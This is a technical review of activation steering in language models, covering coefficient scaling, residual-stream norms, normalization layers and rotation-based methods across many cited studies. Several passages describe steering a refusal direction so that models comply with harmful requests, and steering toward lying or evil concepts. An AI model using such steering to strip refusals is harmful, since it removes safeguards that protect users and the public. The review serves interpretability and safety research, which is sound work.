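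The dominant words name a concept but do not necessarily express it. For example, the leading tokens for the lying vector included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", but a model that repeats these words is not lying.

This weakens another of the paper's measurements. For each coefficient, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. The results mostly followed the S-shaped curve their theory predicts. But the instructions told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so output that scored high at a large coefficient could still be useless. The judge also found the concept too often at small coefficients. When a small Gemma model steered toward evil wrote words like "cold" or "sad", the judge often counted them as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of related words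 that should not count, removed most of this false rise in scores at small coefficients.

### A huge coefficient at a few positions

In 2023, researchers steering GPT-2 XL found a case that seemed to contradict all this. They subtracted the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger", multiplied the difference by 2,000, and added it before layer 20. Given a prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise, the steered model continued with readable sentences about the stress of being denied a job. On another prompt, they had found that the unmultiplied difference was about as long as an ordinary activation, so η was probably above 1,000.

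The researchers added the vector at only two positions, the first two tokens after the starting marker. The limit applies almost exactly at those positions, and another researcher who examined the example found that the predictions there stopped changing at layer 20. But the model never uses those predictions, because it generates the next word from the prediction at the last position, where the researchers had not added the vector.

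The other positions can receive the vector only through attention, and attention reads a normalized copy. What one head passes from a steered position to a later one is

a · O N(h + αv)

where a is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1, and O is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. For large α this tends to a · O N(v). The later position therefore gets about the same contribution at α = 2,000 as at α = 20,000. The prompt's other tokens keep their own streams, and layers 0 to 19 could still read the first two words because the addition came after them.

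The wedding vector from the same experiments wrecked the output at a coefficient of only 100. It came from two sentences of different lengths and covered about six of the eight words in its prompt. The researchers said they did not know why 2,000 worked and 100 did not. A reader suggested that the two wedding sentences were too similar for their difference to mean much. Another plausible explanation is the number of overwritten positions, since overwriting six can do more harm than overwriting two. Repeating both experiments with the vectors on the same number of positions in the same prompt would help separate these explanations.

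Even when the added vector's contribution is bounded, it can also disrupt the model's output. With a coefficient of 1,000, a vector made from random keystrokes led GPT-2 XL to write keyboard-mashing nonsense.

The last position of the prompt is a special case because its prediction becomes the first generated word. When the researchers added a much weaker wedding vector there, four of the five most likely next tokens after "said" were "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer", which make sense after "wedding" but not after "said". In some runs, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered only the last token and saw the same peaks and domination by concept words as when they steered the whole prompt. This agrees with the proof, in which the limit at one position requires a nonzero vector only at that position.

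### Steering every position

The dog example worked because some tokens were left intact, and steering all positions leaves none. Once every prompt position holds almost the same vector, the layers after the addition can't get any information from the prompt, so the first generated word comes from the fixed distribution.

If the researcher steers the generated tokens as well as the prompt, the model draws each new token from the same distribution, whatever it has already written. A model that always picks the likeliest token would then repeat one token forever. If steering stops at the end of the prompt, the model may partly recover, because the generated tokens have ordinary residual streams and can still attend to the prompt in the layers before the steered one, where nothing has changed.

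*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four choices of position for difference-of-means vectors and lists the largest steering factor it used for each.

| Steered positions | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The experiments used steering strengths up to 10 to 16 times higher when they steered only the last prompt token than when they steered the whole prompt. The number of steered positions doesn't explain the limits in the table, because steering all generated tokens can affect many positions and still has the higher limit. The two rows with high limits leave most or all of the prompt unsteered, which fits the idea that losing the information in the prompt causes much of the damage. This evidence is indirect, because the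 limits are the ends of the tested ranges, not measured points of collapse.

Some methods steer only a few positions, which can be enough. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prefix steering, which adds the vector only at the final input token and the first few generated tokens. The steered positions affect later tokens only through attention, so the effect depends on how much attention those positions receive. An attention weight of 0.02 passes on a fiftieth of the head's full contribution, and increasing the coefficient can't raise that share unless the attention weight also rises.

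Collapse under strong steering also occurs in much larger models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5 27B and scored its answers to 313 harmful requests for coherence, from 0 to 100. At α = 3, only 20% of the answers scored above 50, and at α = 5 only 1.3% did. The average score fell from 26 to 4, and some of the output consisted of repeated markers or almost no text. Coefficients this small can cause collapse because the vectors are not of unit length and because sixteen additions accumulate in the stream. According to the paper, these results do not show a sharp transition. A gradual decline is compatible with the theorem, which determines the endpoint but not the coefficient at which a model gets close to it, so researchers who want to use the onset of collapse as an upper limit on α have to measure it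 for each model.

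## Experiments that separate direction from norm

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the norm of the residual stream, so a sweep over coefficients cannot show which change makes the output collapse. Some researchers attribute the collapse to the norm, and replace the addition with a rotation that turns the activation toward the steering direction without changing its length. Others have changed the norm while holding the direction fixed, to test whether preserving the norm helps.

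### The case for rotation

*Angular Steering* is motivated by the difficulty of tuning steering coefficients. Activation norms grow with depth, so a coefficient that suits one layer fails at another, while a rotation angle has the same meaning at every layer. Vu and Nguyen also point out that RMSNorm rescales every activation to the same norm before it enters a sublayer. They take this as a sign that models store information in direction rather than magnitude, which makes rotation the natural way to edit an activation.

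Their method rotates within one fixed plane. Its first axis b₁ is the steering direction, and its second axis b₂ comes from a principal component analysis of the steering directions found at different layers. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, the steered activation is

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

where θ is the target angle. Everything outside the plane stays as it was, and the length of h does not change. The plane also limits the edit. An activation with only a tenth of its length in the plane can reach an alignment of at most 0.1 with the steering direction.

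Vu and Nguyen built a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and varied the angle θ around the full circle in 10-degree steps. As θ changed, their six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. Models with 7 billion parameters or more wrote coherent text at every angle. The two 3-billion-parameter models often became incoherent over a wide range of angles, unless the method rotated only activations that already pointed toward refusal. The method kept every activation's norm fixed, so a fixed norm does not by itself keep a model fluent.

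The RMSNorm argument also weakens the objection to addition, because the next sublayer receives the same vector whether or not the researcher restores the norm. *Angular Steering* avoids the issue by rotating the normalized copy of the residual stream that each attention and MLP sublayer receives. The rotation therefore affects the residual stream only through the sublayers' outputs.

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the residual stream itself. They object that addition multiplies the norm by a factor that depends on both the coefficient and the token's alignment, which they call uncontrolled distortion. (It is the factor √(1 + 2cη + η²) derived earlier.) Their method moves the activation along the shortest arc toward u:

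h′ = r (sin((1 − f)φ) ĥ + sin(fφ) u) / sin φ

Here φ is the angle between h and u, and f is the fraction of that angle to cover. A token perpendicular to u with f = 0.5 turns by 45 degrees and keeps its norm. Addition needs η = 1 for the same turn and makes the token 1.41 times as long. A gate sets f separately for each token. It does not turn tokens that already lean toward the desired behaviour, and it turns the others further the more they lean the other way. *Spherical Steering* compares the rotation, in its conference summary, to turning a compass needle without changing its length.

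Their evidence on the norm comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average norm at the last token of a true answer differed from that of a false answer by less than 1% at every layer. They conclude that truthfulness must be encoded in the direction.

They then steered toward truthful answers and compared the results with those of contrastive activation addition (CAA), the additive method of Panickssery and colleagues. The quality score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

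| Model | Method | Multiple choice (average) | Quality of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| | CAA | 40.5% | 49.7% |
| | spherical | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | none | 39.2% | 74.4% |
| | CAA | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| | spherical | 51.6% | 77.8% |

Spherical steering clearly outperforms CAA, but the methods differ in more than the norm. Spherical steering also has a gate and rotates each token's activation by its own angle. In one experiment, You et al. removed the gate and compared the methods at equal reductions in the activations' effective rank, a measure of how many directions they spread over. Rotation gave 8–10% higher multiple-choice accuracy, but the angles could still differ between the methods.

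Rotation can also make a model's answers much worse. You et al. raised the maximum steering strength in steps at layer 24 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The share of truthful answers rose from 49% to 97%, but the share of informative ones fell from 97% to 12%. The quality score was 36% without steering, peaked at 54%, and ended at 11%.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports a later result that favours rotation, from steering against several categories of harm at once. A spherical update defended against harmful prompts better than a matched additive update along the tangent of the sphere, and both left the activations of harmless prompts mostly in place. If the two updates had the same step size, the additive one rotated the activations less, because a step equal in length to the activation's norm gives a rotation of 45 degrees along the tangent and 57 degrees along the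 arc. This smaller rotation could explain part of the difference in defence.

### Six methods at one layer

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their 2026 study to separate these properties. They used the same seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as in their norm measurements, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: TruthfulQA, the review datasets SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each model and dataset, they built one difference-of-means direction from 256 pairs of examples and used it for every method. They steered a single layer, 75% of the way through the model, at every token position.

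| Method | What it does | Norm | Alignment with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | adds αu, with one α for all tokens | changes | differs between tokens |
| Renormalized addition | adds αu, then restores the old norm | fixed | differs between tokens |
| Matched addition | adds αu, with α computed for each token | changes | the same for all tokens |
| Spherical steering | rotates each token to alignment t | fixed | the same for all tokens |
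| Fixed-angle rotation | rotates each token by the same angle | fixed | differs between tokens |
| Scaled spherical steering | rotates to t, then multiplies the norm by β | set by β | the same for all tokens |

Aparin and Gaintseva's version of spherical steering moves every token to the same target alignment, including tokens that already exceed it, whereas You and colleagues rotate each token through a fraction of its angle to the steering direction. For methods that don't fix the alignment, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the setting at which the average alignment matched the target.

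Matched addition and spherical steering form the most useful pair. Both send a token to exactly the same direction, so they differ only in length. Matched addition leaves the part of h perpendicular to u untouched, which means that it multiplies the norm by

√(1 − c²) / √(1 − t²)

For a token that starts perpendicular to u, this factor is 1.05 at a target alignment of 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7.

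They scored each method on its own task, for example by the share of generated continuations with positive sentiment. To measure damage, they computed the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

### What probes find in the norm

Before steering, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from an activation. One probe received the raw activation, another the activation scaled to length 1, and a third only the norm. On SST-2 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%, respectively. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and the norm-only probe scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

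Part of this result follows almost automatically for the Llama and Qwen models, because their norms vary little at the last prompt token and scaling to length 1 hardly changes the data. Gemma 2 9B is a harder test because its norms vary much more. Its raw and scaled probes still agreed within a point, and the norm still predicted nothing. But the Gemma probes were weak in general, with even the raw activation giving only 57.6% on TruthfulQA, so there was little information to locate.

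A linear probe on the norm alone can only detect whether one class has longer activations than the other. It would miss a concept associated with both unusually short and unusually long activations. It also measures what a classifier can extract from ordinary activations, not how the model behaves when someone changes the norm. The findings of You and colleagues on true and false answers have the same limitation.

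### Restoring the norm after an addition

Aparin and Gaintseva found that plain addition and renormalized addition, which shrinks the stream back to its old length, performed similarly on the tasks and on perplexity for most target alignments. This suggests that the longer stream is not the main cause of damage from additive steering.

Fixed-angle rotation and renormalized addition both preserve the norm, but rotation gave much higher perplexity at high target alignments. For the same average alignment, addition turns long activations less than short ones, while rotation turns them all by the same angle. The starting token is the extreme case, because ordinary addition barely turns it and rotation turns it as far as any other token. If the steering included that token, rotation would have disturbed a direction that is nearly constant in ordinary text. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the perplexity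 gap to the distribution of alignments over tokens and do not single out the starting token.

Matched addition and spherical steering behaved almost identically at low targets. At high targets, their task scores were comparable on average, but spherical steering had much higher perplexity and lost much more MMLU accuracy. For each token, both methods produce the same direction, so the extra damage must come from keeping the norm at its original value.

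This result helps explain why spherical steering did so well against CAA. In Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison, spherical steering had the highest task score even at a moderate target of 0.5, but matched addition, which lets the norm grow, was more stable. Spherical steering's advantage over plain addition may come from choosing the rotation separately for each token, which matched addition also does.

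### Raising the norm at a fixed alignment

The most direct test uses scaled spherical steering. After the steering step, the activation is

h′ = βr (tu + √(1 − t²) v)

where v is the unit vector along the perpendicular part of h. Changing β changes the length and nothing else. Aparin and Gaintseva tried four values of β at each of four target alignments. The table gives the average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

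| Target alignment | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At an alignment of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Strong steering did more harm in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the longer activation helped there too, lowering the perplexity ratio from 453 to 282. At an alignment of 0.1, the norm hardly mattered, and the longest setting did slightly worse than the others.

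Task scores moved much less. The table below gives the average change in percentage points compared with no steering.

| Target alignment | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | +6.5 | +6.0 | +6.2 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | +6.7 | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +3.9 | +4.8 |

Scores at a given alignment differed by at most about 2.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls stability, which is a fair summary for alignments of 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.7, however, the gain from steering more than doubled between β = 0.9 and β = 1.2, although the change was small in points.

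The practical benefit is smaller than a factor of 1.8 suggests, because a model whose perplexity is 83.5 times the normal value is still unusable. Cross-entropy rises by about 4.4 instead of 5.0. These results also give no reason to choose an alignment of 0.7, since 0.3 gives a larger gain on the tasks at a perplexity ratio of 1.7. At 0.3, raising the norm by 20% improved perplexity by only about 1%, so the norm mattered most where the steering was already too strong to be useful.

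A separate test kept the norm and the alignment fixed and turned only the rest of the activation, v. Turning v by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by 22% to 23%. Turning it toward directions in which activations vary a lot did the most harm. These averages come from only a few completed runs, but they show that perplexity can rise even when the steering direction has exactly the intended alignment.

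### Why a longer activation might help

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that an activation of fixed length has limited representational capacity, which the steered concept must share with everything else the model represents about the text. At an alignment of 0.7 with the steering direction, the perpendicular component shrinks to 71% of its full length, and lengthening the activation restores some of the lost length.

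The next sublayer's normalized input is the same at β = 0.9 and β = 1.2, so any effect of β has to come from what the sublayers then write to the residual stream.

Another explanation is that later writes turn a longer stream less, as the geometry derived earlier implies. A perpendicular write 30% as long as the stream at β = 1 turns the stream by 18.4 degrees at β = 0.9, 16.7 degrees at β = 1 and 14.0 degrees at β = 1.2. After strong steering, the later sublayers receive unusual inputs, so many of their writes may be wrong, and a longer stream limits the harm. After weak steering, their writes are mostly right, so weakening them does a little harm. This matches the table, where a larger β helps at high alignments and slightly hurts at an alignment of 0.1.

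A modified version of the capacity idea also fits the results. Later layers learned to add their writes to content of a certain size. Spherical steering shrinks the content perpendicular to the steering direction, so the same writes become too large relative to it. At alignment t, the value of β that restores this content to its original length is 1/√(1 − t²), which is 1.01 at an alignment of 0.1, 1.05 at 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. The best β in the sweep also rises with alignment, though four values of β can show this only roughly.

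The paper does not settle which explanation is right, but a sweep past β = 1.4 at an alignment of 0.7 might. The improvement should stop at around 1.4 if it depends on the size of the old content, and continue if it depends on resistance to bad writes. A researcher could also measure how far each later write turns the stream at each β.

Neither account easily explains why Aparin and Gaintseva found hardly any difference in perplexity between plain and renormalized addition. At an average alignment of 0.7, plain addition leaves a typical token roughly 1.4 times as long as renormalized addition does, and both accounts predict a clear difference. One possible reason for the small difference is that methods with a target for each token also rotate tokens that a fixed coefficient barely affects, such as the starting token, and the norm could matter mainly for those tokens. Repeating both comparisons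 without steering the starting token would test this.

The study has other limits, some of which are listed in the paper. It tested steering at only one layer per model, with a quarter of the model remaining, so a longer stream had relatively few later writes to resist. If the resistance account is right, β should matter more at earlier layers. All results come from one random seed, two splits of the data and one way of building the steering direction. At high alignments, the largest β tested worked best, so the sweep did not find the optimum. The paper also counts wins for each β out of 70, although seven models, four datasets and two splits make 56.

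### A vector placed after the normalization layer

Another kind of experiment moves the steering vector from one side of a normalization layer to the other. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze the model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. In each run they trained one vector, at the output of one layer, then averaged the model's accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

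Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% without a vector. Under the same sampling, vectors at most layers raised its accuracy to between 35% and 40%, with two neighbouring layers as exceptions.

| Layer of the vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 22 | 35.5% |
| 23 | 20.9% |
| 24 | 21.1% |
| 25 | 38.2% |

To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at several points between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector placed right after layer 25's input normalization recovered most of the lost accuracy and roughly matched the vector at layer 25's output. They conclude that this normalization layer limits the effect of vectors added before it.

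The experiment shows that a vector's position relative to a normalization layer can matter a great deal, but moving the vector changes more than the rescaling. A vector added at the output of layer 24 stays in the residual stream and reaches every later layer. A vector inserted after the input normalization of layer 25 enters only that layer's attention, and it affects the rest of the model only through what attention writes.

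Because the residual stream is additive, the weak result at layer 24 is also puzzling. If a researcher added the successful layer 25 vector at layer 24 instead, it would still reach the output of layer 25 intact. The only difference is that layer 25 would also receive it as input. So either layer 25 responds to such a vector in a harmful way, or training failed to find a good vector at layer 24.

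Normalization could cause such a training failure. It divides the gradient by the scale of the activation, as in the Jacobian of Chen and colleagues, so a vector added to a stream with a very large norm learns slowly. The learned gains of that one normalization layer could also shrink helpful directions. But stream norms grow gradually through most of a model, and the vectors at layers 22 and 25 trained well, so a large norm alone is unlikely to be the cause. Comparing η for the trained vectors at layers 22 to 25 would help to test this.

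The drop may also be specific to this model. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable dip between layers 22 and 25. In Qwen, choosing the most likely token at every step instead of sampling narrowed the gap, giving 31.4% at layer 23, 33.4% at layer 24 and 40.8% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues tested the insertion points only for layer 24, so extending the explanation to layer 23 is an inference.

### Neurons that act through the final norm

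Some neurons in trained models change the output through the final normalization layer without favouring any token. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained what these neurons do.

The unembedding matrix W maps a few directions of the stream to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no effect on any logit. These neurons write almost exclusively into this small space. Their writes add almost nothing to the logits directly, but they lengthen the stream, so the final normalization layer divides it by a larger number. If the write is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and η times as long, every logit shrinks by the factor 1/√(1 + η²).

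If two tokens' logits differ by 4, one token is about 55 times as likely as the other. A write with η = 0.5 reduces the difference to 3.58 and the ratio to 36. With η = 1, the difference is 2.83 and the ratio is 17. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting one neuron at a time to its average value and measuring the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the denominator of the final LayerNorm held at its original value. The two measurements agreed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six of the suspected neurons. In some cases, the effect almost disappeared when the denominator could not change. They found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The neurons are also active when a model repeats a passage from earlier in the text, where they make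 the model less certain and so limit its loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

These neurons are consistent with the claim that a pre-norm model's output does not depend on the norm of its final stream. They change the output by adding length in a direction that W ignores, which changes the direction of the normalized stream.

A steering vector can accidentally have the same effect, because any part of it that lies in these directions makes the model less confident without favoring any word. A random vector in GPT-2 small has less than 2% of its squared length there, but a vector from real activations may have more, since the model writes into that space. Increasing the norm of the residual stream also weakens the neurons' effect. If the norm rises by 20% and a neuron's write stays the same, an η of 0.5 falls to 0.42, and the neuron can lower the model's confidence less.

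### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Another way to isolate the role of normalization is to remove it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by with its average at that point in the model. Because this average is a constant, the operation becomes a linear map.

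Replacing every normalization layer at once broke the models, so Baroni and colleagues replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly on web text after each change, for 300 to 800 steps in total. They started with the layers before the MLPs, then replaced those before attention, and then the one before the unembedding. They also added a penalty that pushed tokens toward similar standard deviations at the end of the model. They left the first token out of the penalty's target because its scale is far from typical.

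On held-out web text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a cross-entropy of 2.505, against 2.480 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same extra training. The gap was 0.067 for GPT-2 small. It did not close with longer training, so LayerNorm seems to give a small lasting benefit. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling.

This agrees with the probe results. If the norms at a given layer are similar for most tokens, dividing by the average has nearly the same effect as dividing by each token's own norm, and the model loses little information. The penalty in training made the norms even more similar, so these models differ from GPT-2 in more than the missing normalization.

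The models without LayerNorm also support the account of the confidence neurons. Writing into the ignored directions should have no effect when the denominator is constant, and Baroni and colleagues confirmed that these neurons are inactive in those models. Each attention head's contribution to the logits also became exactly additive. Researchers often estimate this contribution by treating the final denominator as fixed. That estimate was off by 49% of the true effect on average in the original GPT-2 small, and the error was zero without LayerNorm.

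Removing layer normalization should noticeably affect steering. With a constant denominator, a strong vector no longer shrinks the original content, and its own contribution keeps growing in proportion to α. The logits also have no fixed limit, as in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. There was a hint of this in the converted GPT-2 XL's results on ordinary text. Its average cross-entropy on The Pile, a large mixed collection, was 130, although its median was close to the original model's. Almost all of the loss came from a very small number of sequences with control characters and other tokens absent from the training text. Baroni and colleagues attributed this loss to extreme overconfidence.

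Running the same coefficient sweep on GPT-2 XL with and without LayerNorm would measure how much of the damage from a strong steering vector comes from LayerNorm shrinking the original content. The vector would have to be rebuilt for each version, since the extra training used to remove LayerNorm changes the activations.

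## Setting steering strength relative to the residual stream norm

Many 2026 papers choose the relative strength η first and compute the coefficient from it:

α = η r

Xenos and colleagues try values of η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which moves a model's prose between calm and storm, tries eight values from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Readers can compare these ranges directly, unlike raw coefficients. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, uses coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model.

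The gap more likely comes from the norms of the two residual streams than from a difference in how the two sets of steering directions were scaled, which that paper gives as the main cause. Its formula divides each direction by its own length before multiplying by the coefficient, so the added vector is exactly as long as the coefficient in both models. If the norms resemble the averages of 35 and 772 that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* measured in a Llama and a Gemma model, the coefficients correspond to η of 0.23 to 0.40 in Llama and 0.26 to 1.55 in Gemma.

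### Per-token norm, layer mean and layer median

Three versions of r are in use. Xenos and colleagues take each token's own norm:

αₜ = η ‖hₜ‖

Raj and the *Typhoon* study use the mean norm at the layer:

α = η · (1/T) Σ ‖hₜ‖, summed over T tokens

A study of a speech model by Kuli (2026), *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, uses the median:

α = η · median(‖h₁‖, …, ‖h_T‖)

Suppose η = 0.3 and five tokens at the steered layer have norms of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 220. The mean norm is 120, which gives a coefficient of 36, and the median is 100, which gives a coefficient of 30.

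| Norm of the token | α from the token's own norm | Actual η with the mean (α = 36) | Actual η with the median (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 90 | 27 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 110 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 220 | 66 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

One token with a large norm raises the mean enough that a steering vector scaled to the mean is too strong for the other four tokens. It hardly affects the median, so the median is also safer when the sample includes a starting token with massive activations. The choice between mean and median matters little for generated tokens in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, because those tokens' norms vary little.

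Scaling the steering vector to each token's residual stream norm rotates activations that point in the same direction by the same angle, whatever their norms. It also adds a very large vector to the starting token, which has a very large norm, unless the researcher excludes that token.

A layer's mean activation norm can be a poor guide to steering strength when the tokens in the average differ from the tokens being steered. In the Qwen model of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the mean over prompt tokens implies that adding a vector of length 1,000 should lengthen an activation by a factor of 1.18. The measured factor was 1.57, which a perpendicular vector produces at η ≈ 1.21, about twice the intended 0.63. The paper attributes the gap to the smaller activation norms of generated tokens. But it averaged the measured factor over prompt tokens, so the gap may instead arise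 because most prompt tokens have norms far below a mean that includes the starting token.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) rescales each steering vector to the norm of the average activation. That norm is smaller than the average norm of the activations, because activations that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If every activation has norm 100 and a typical pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average activation has a norm of about 71. A steering vector with that norm has η ≈ 0.71 by the layer-mean formula, although a reader might assume η = 1.

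### The length of the contrast as a unit

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, argues against using the residual norm as the unit of steering strength. Zhou added a fear direction to a model that judges earthquake damage from photographs, to make it more ready to declare buildings unsafe. Residual norms ran from 244 to 391, but the difference between the average activations of two classes of images had a norm of only 33 to 59. A vector with η = 1 is therefore about seven times as long as that difference. Zhou uses the length of the difference as the unit instead, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two class averages.

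The objection applies only to η = 1, so η can still be used as a measure. A strength of k in contrast units equals η = k‖v‖/r, so Zhou's unit corresponds to η ≈ 0.14. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that raw difference vectors in the Qwen3 models had norms between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual norm. A multiplier of 1 on the raw vector is therefore fairly weak in all these models, but more than twice as strong in some as in others.

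Contrast units are hard to compare across datasets because the length of v depends on how well the example pairs agree. Braun (2026) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the differences for single pairs have similar lengths across datasets, while the averaged vectors have very different lengths. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Suppose each difference is 50 long in two datasets, and a typical pair of differences has a cosine of 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The average over many pairs is then about 35 long in the first dataset and 16 in the second. At the same layer of the same model, a multiplier of 2 would add a vector of length about 71 from the first and 32 from the second.

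### Comparing depths and models at equal η

Raj's experiment comes close to the control that was missing from the layer sweep by Panickssery and colleagues. He added vectors with η = 0.20 at seven depths, from 25% to 75% of the way through Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. At each layer he computed the multiplier as

multiplier = η r / m

where m is the common length to which he had rescaled the behaviour vectors. With r = 100 and m = 15, the multiplier is 1.33.

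He then steered toward one of seven behaviours, such as refusal or sycophancy, and measured how much the probability of each of the other six changed. Over 1,176 measurements, the average change was about 3.6 percentage points near 42% of depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. Since η was constant, differences in norm cannot explain a gap that large, so something else about the layers must matter. But the experiment measured side effects on other behaviours, so the best depth for the intended behaviour could differ.

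For the intended behaviours, Raj still had to choose layers for each model. The best layers were at 35–52% of depth in the three 32-layer models and 63–70% in Qwen2.5. He found them by sweeping multipliers, not η, so differences in norm between a model's layers may have influenced the choice.

Damage followed η more consistently. Raj picked 56 settings, one for each combination of model, behaviour and direction, and measured how much each raised the loss on Wikipedia text. The rank correlation between that increase and η was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both ranked the settings identically. Within single models it ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. The linear correlation was between 0.71 and 0.94 within single models but only 0.63 when all models were pooled, as we would expect if the same η damages some models more than others.

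*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows that comparing models can be misleading when steering strength is set in raw units. It tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, by adding directions for concepts such as Paris and measuring whether related words became more likely. Steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models when the layer and the raw coefficient were fixed. The trend was no longer significant when strength was set as a fraction of the residual stream norm and the layer and strength were chosen on separate concepts.

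Unscaled coefficients were one of three causes of the trend, along with the measure of success and the fixed layer and strength. When the researchers used a stricter measure, which compares the target's words with those of a control concept, they found no significant trend even with unscaled coefficients and a fixed layer and strength. Their estimate is still compatible with a moderate increase, so they did not show that steerability is independent of size.

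Setting strength relative to the residual stream norm did not make a fixed setting reliable. At two thirds of each model's depth and η = 1, the share of concepts that passed all the tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% across five Qwen3 models in order of size. When layer and strength were chosen using separate concepts, the shares rose to 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and every model did best at about 80% of its depth. The effect also rose and then fell as η increased, so η = 1 may be past the peak in some models.

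An informal test suggests that models may share a rough upper limit. A researcher steered Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models toward refusing harmful requests, using α = k r/√d at each layer from 40% to 90% of depth. This gives η = k/√d, or about 0.016 for k = 1 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. All four models collapsed at k = 3. Sixteen such additions would total at most about 0.75 of the norm if they all pointed the same way and the stream did not grow, so the collapse happened at a total strength similar to those in single-layer sweeps. But collapse at the same whole-number k is only loose agreement, and the unsteered Gemma model already scored 98.9% on safety, leaving almost no room to measure a benefit.

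### Equal η with unequal effects

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) report a failure that seems to contradict the case for norm-based strength. They steered Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into thousands of directions. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient, up to 20, that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold, and at layer 22, 73 did. At layer 24, near the end of the 26-layer model, so much of the output was incoherent that they excluded the layer from their main analysis.

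The paper attributes the collapse to the activation norm, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22. In its account, the norm scales the force of each coefficient, so the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24. This would require the method to multiply the coefficient by the norm, but the paper's steering formula has no such factor. With an unscaled coefficient, the larger norm at layer 24 would have made the vector relatively weaker. If the method did scale by the norm, η was the same at both layers, yet the collapse occurred at only one.

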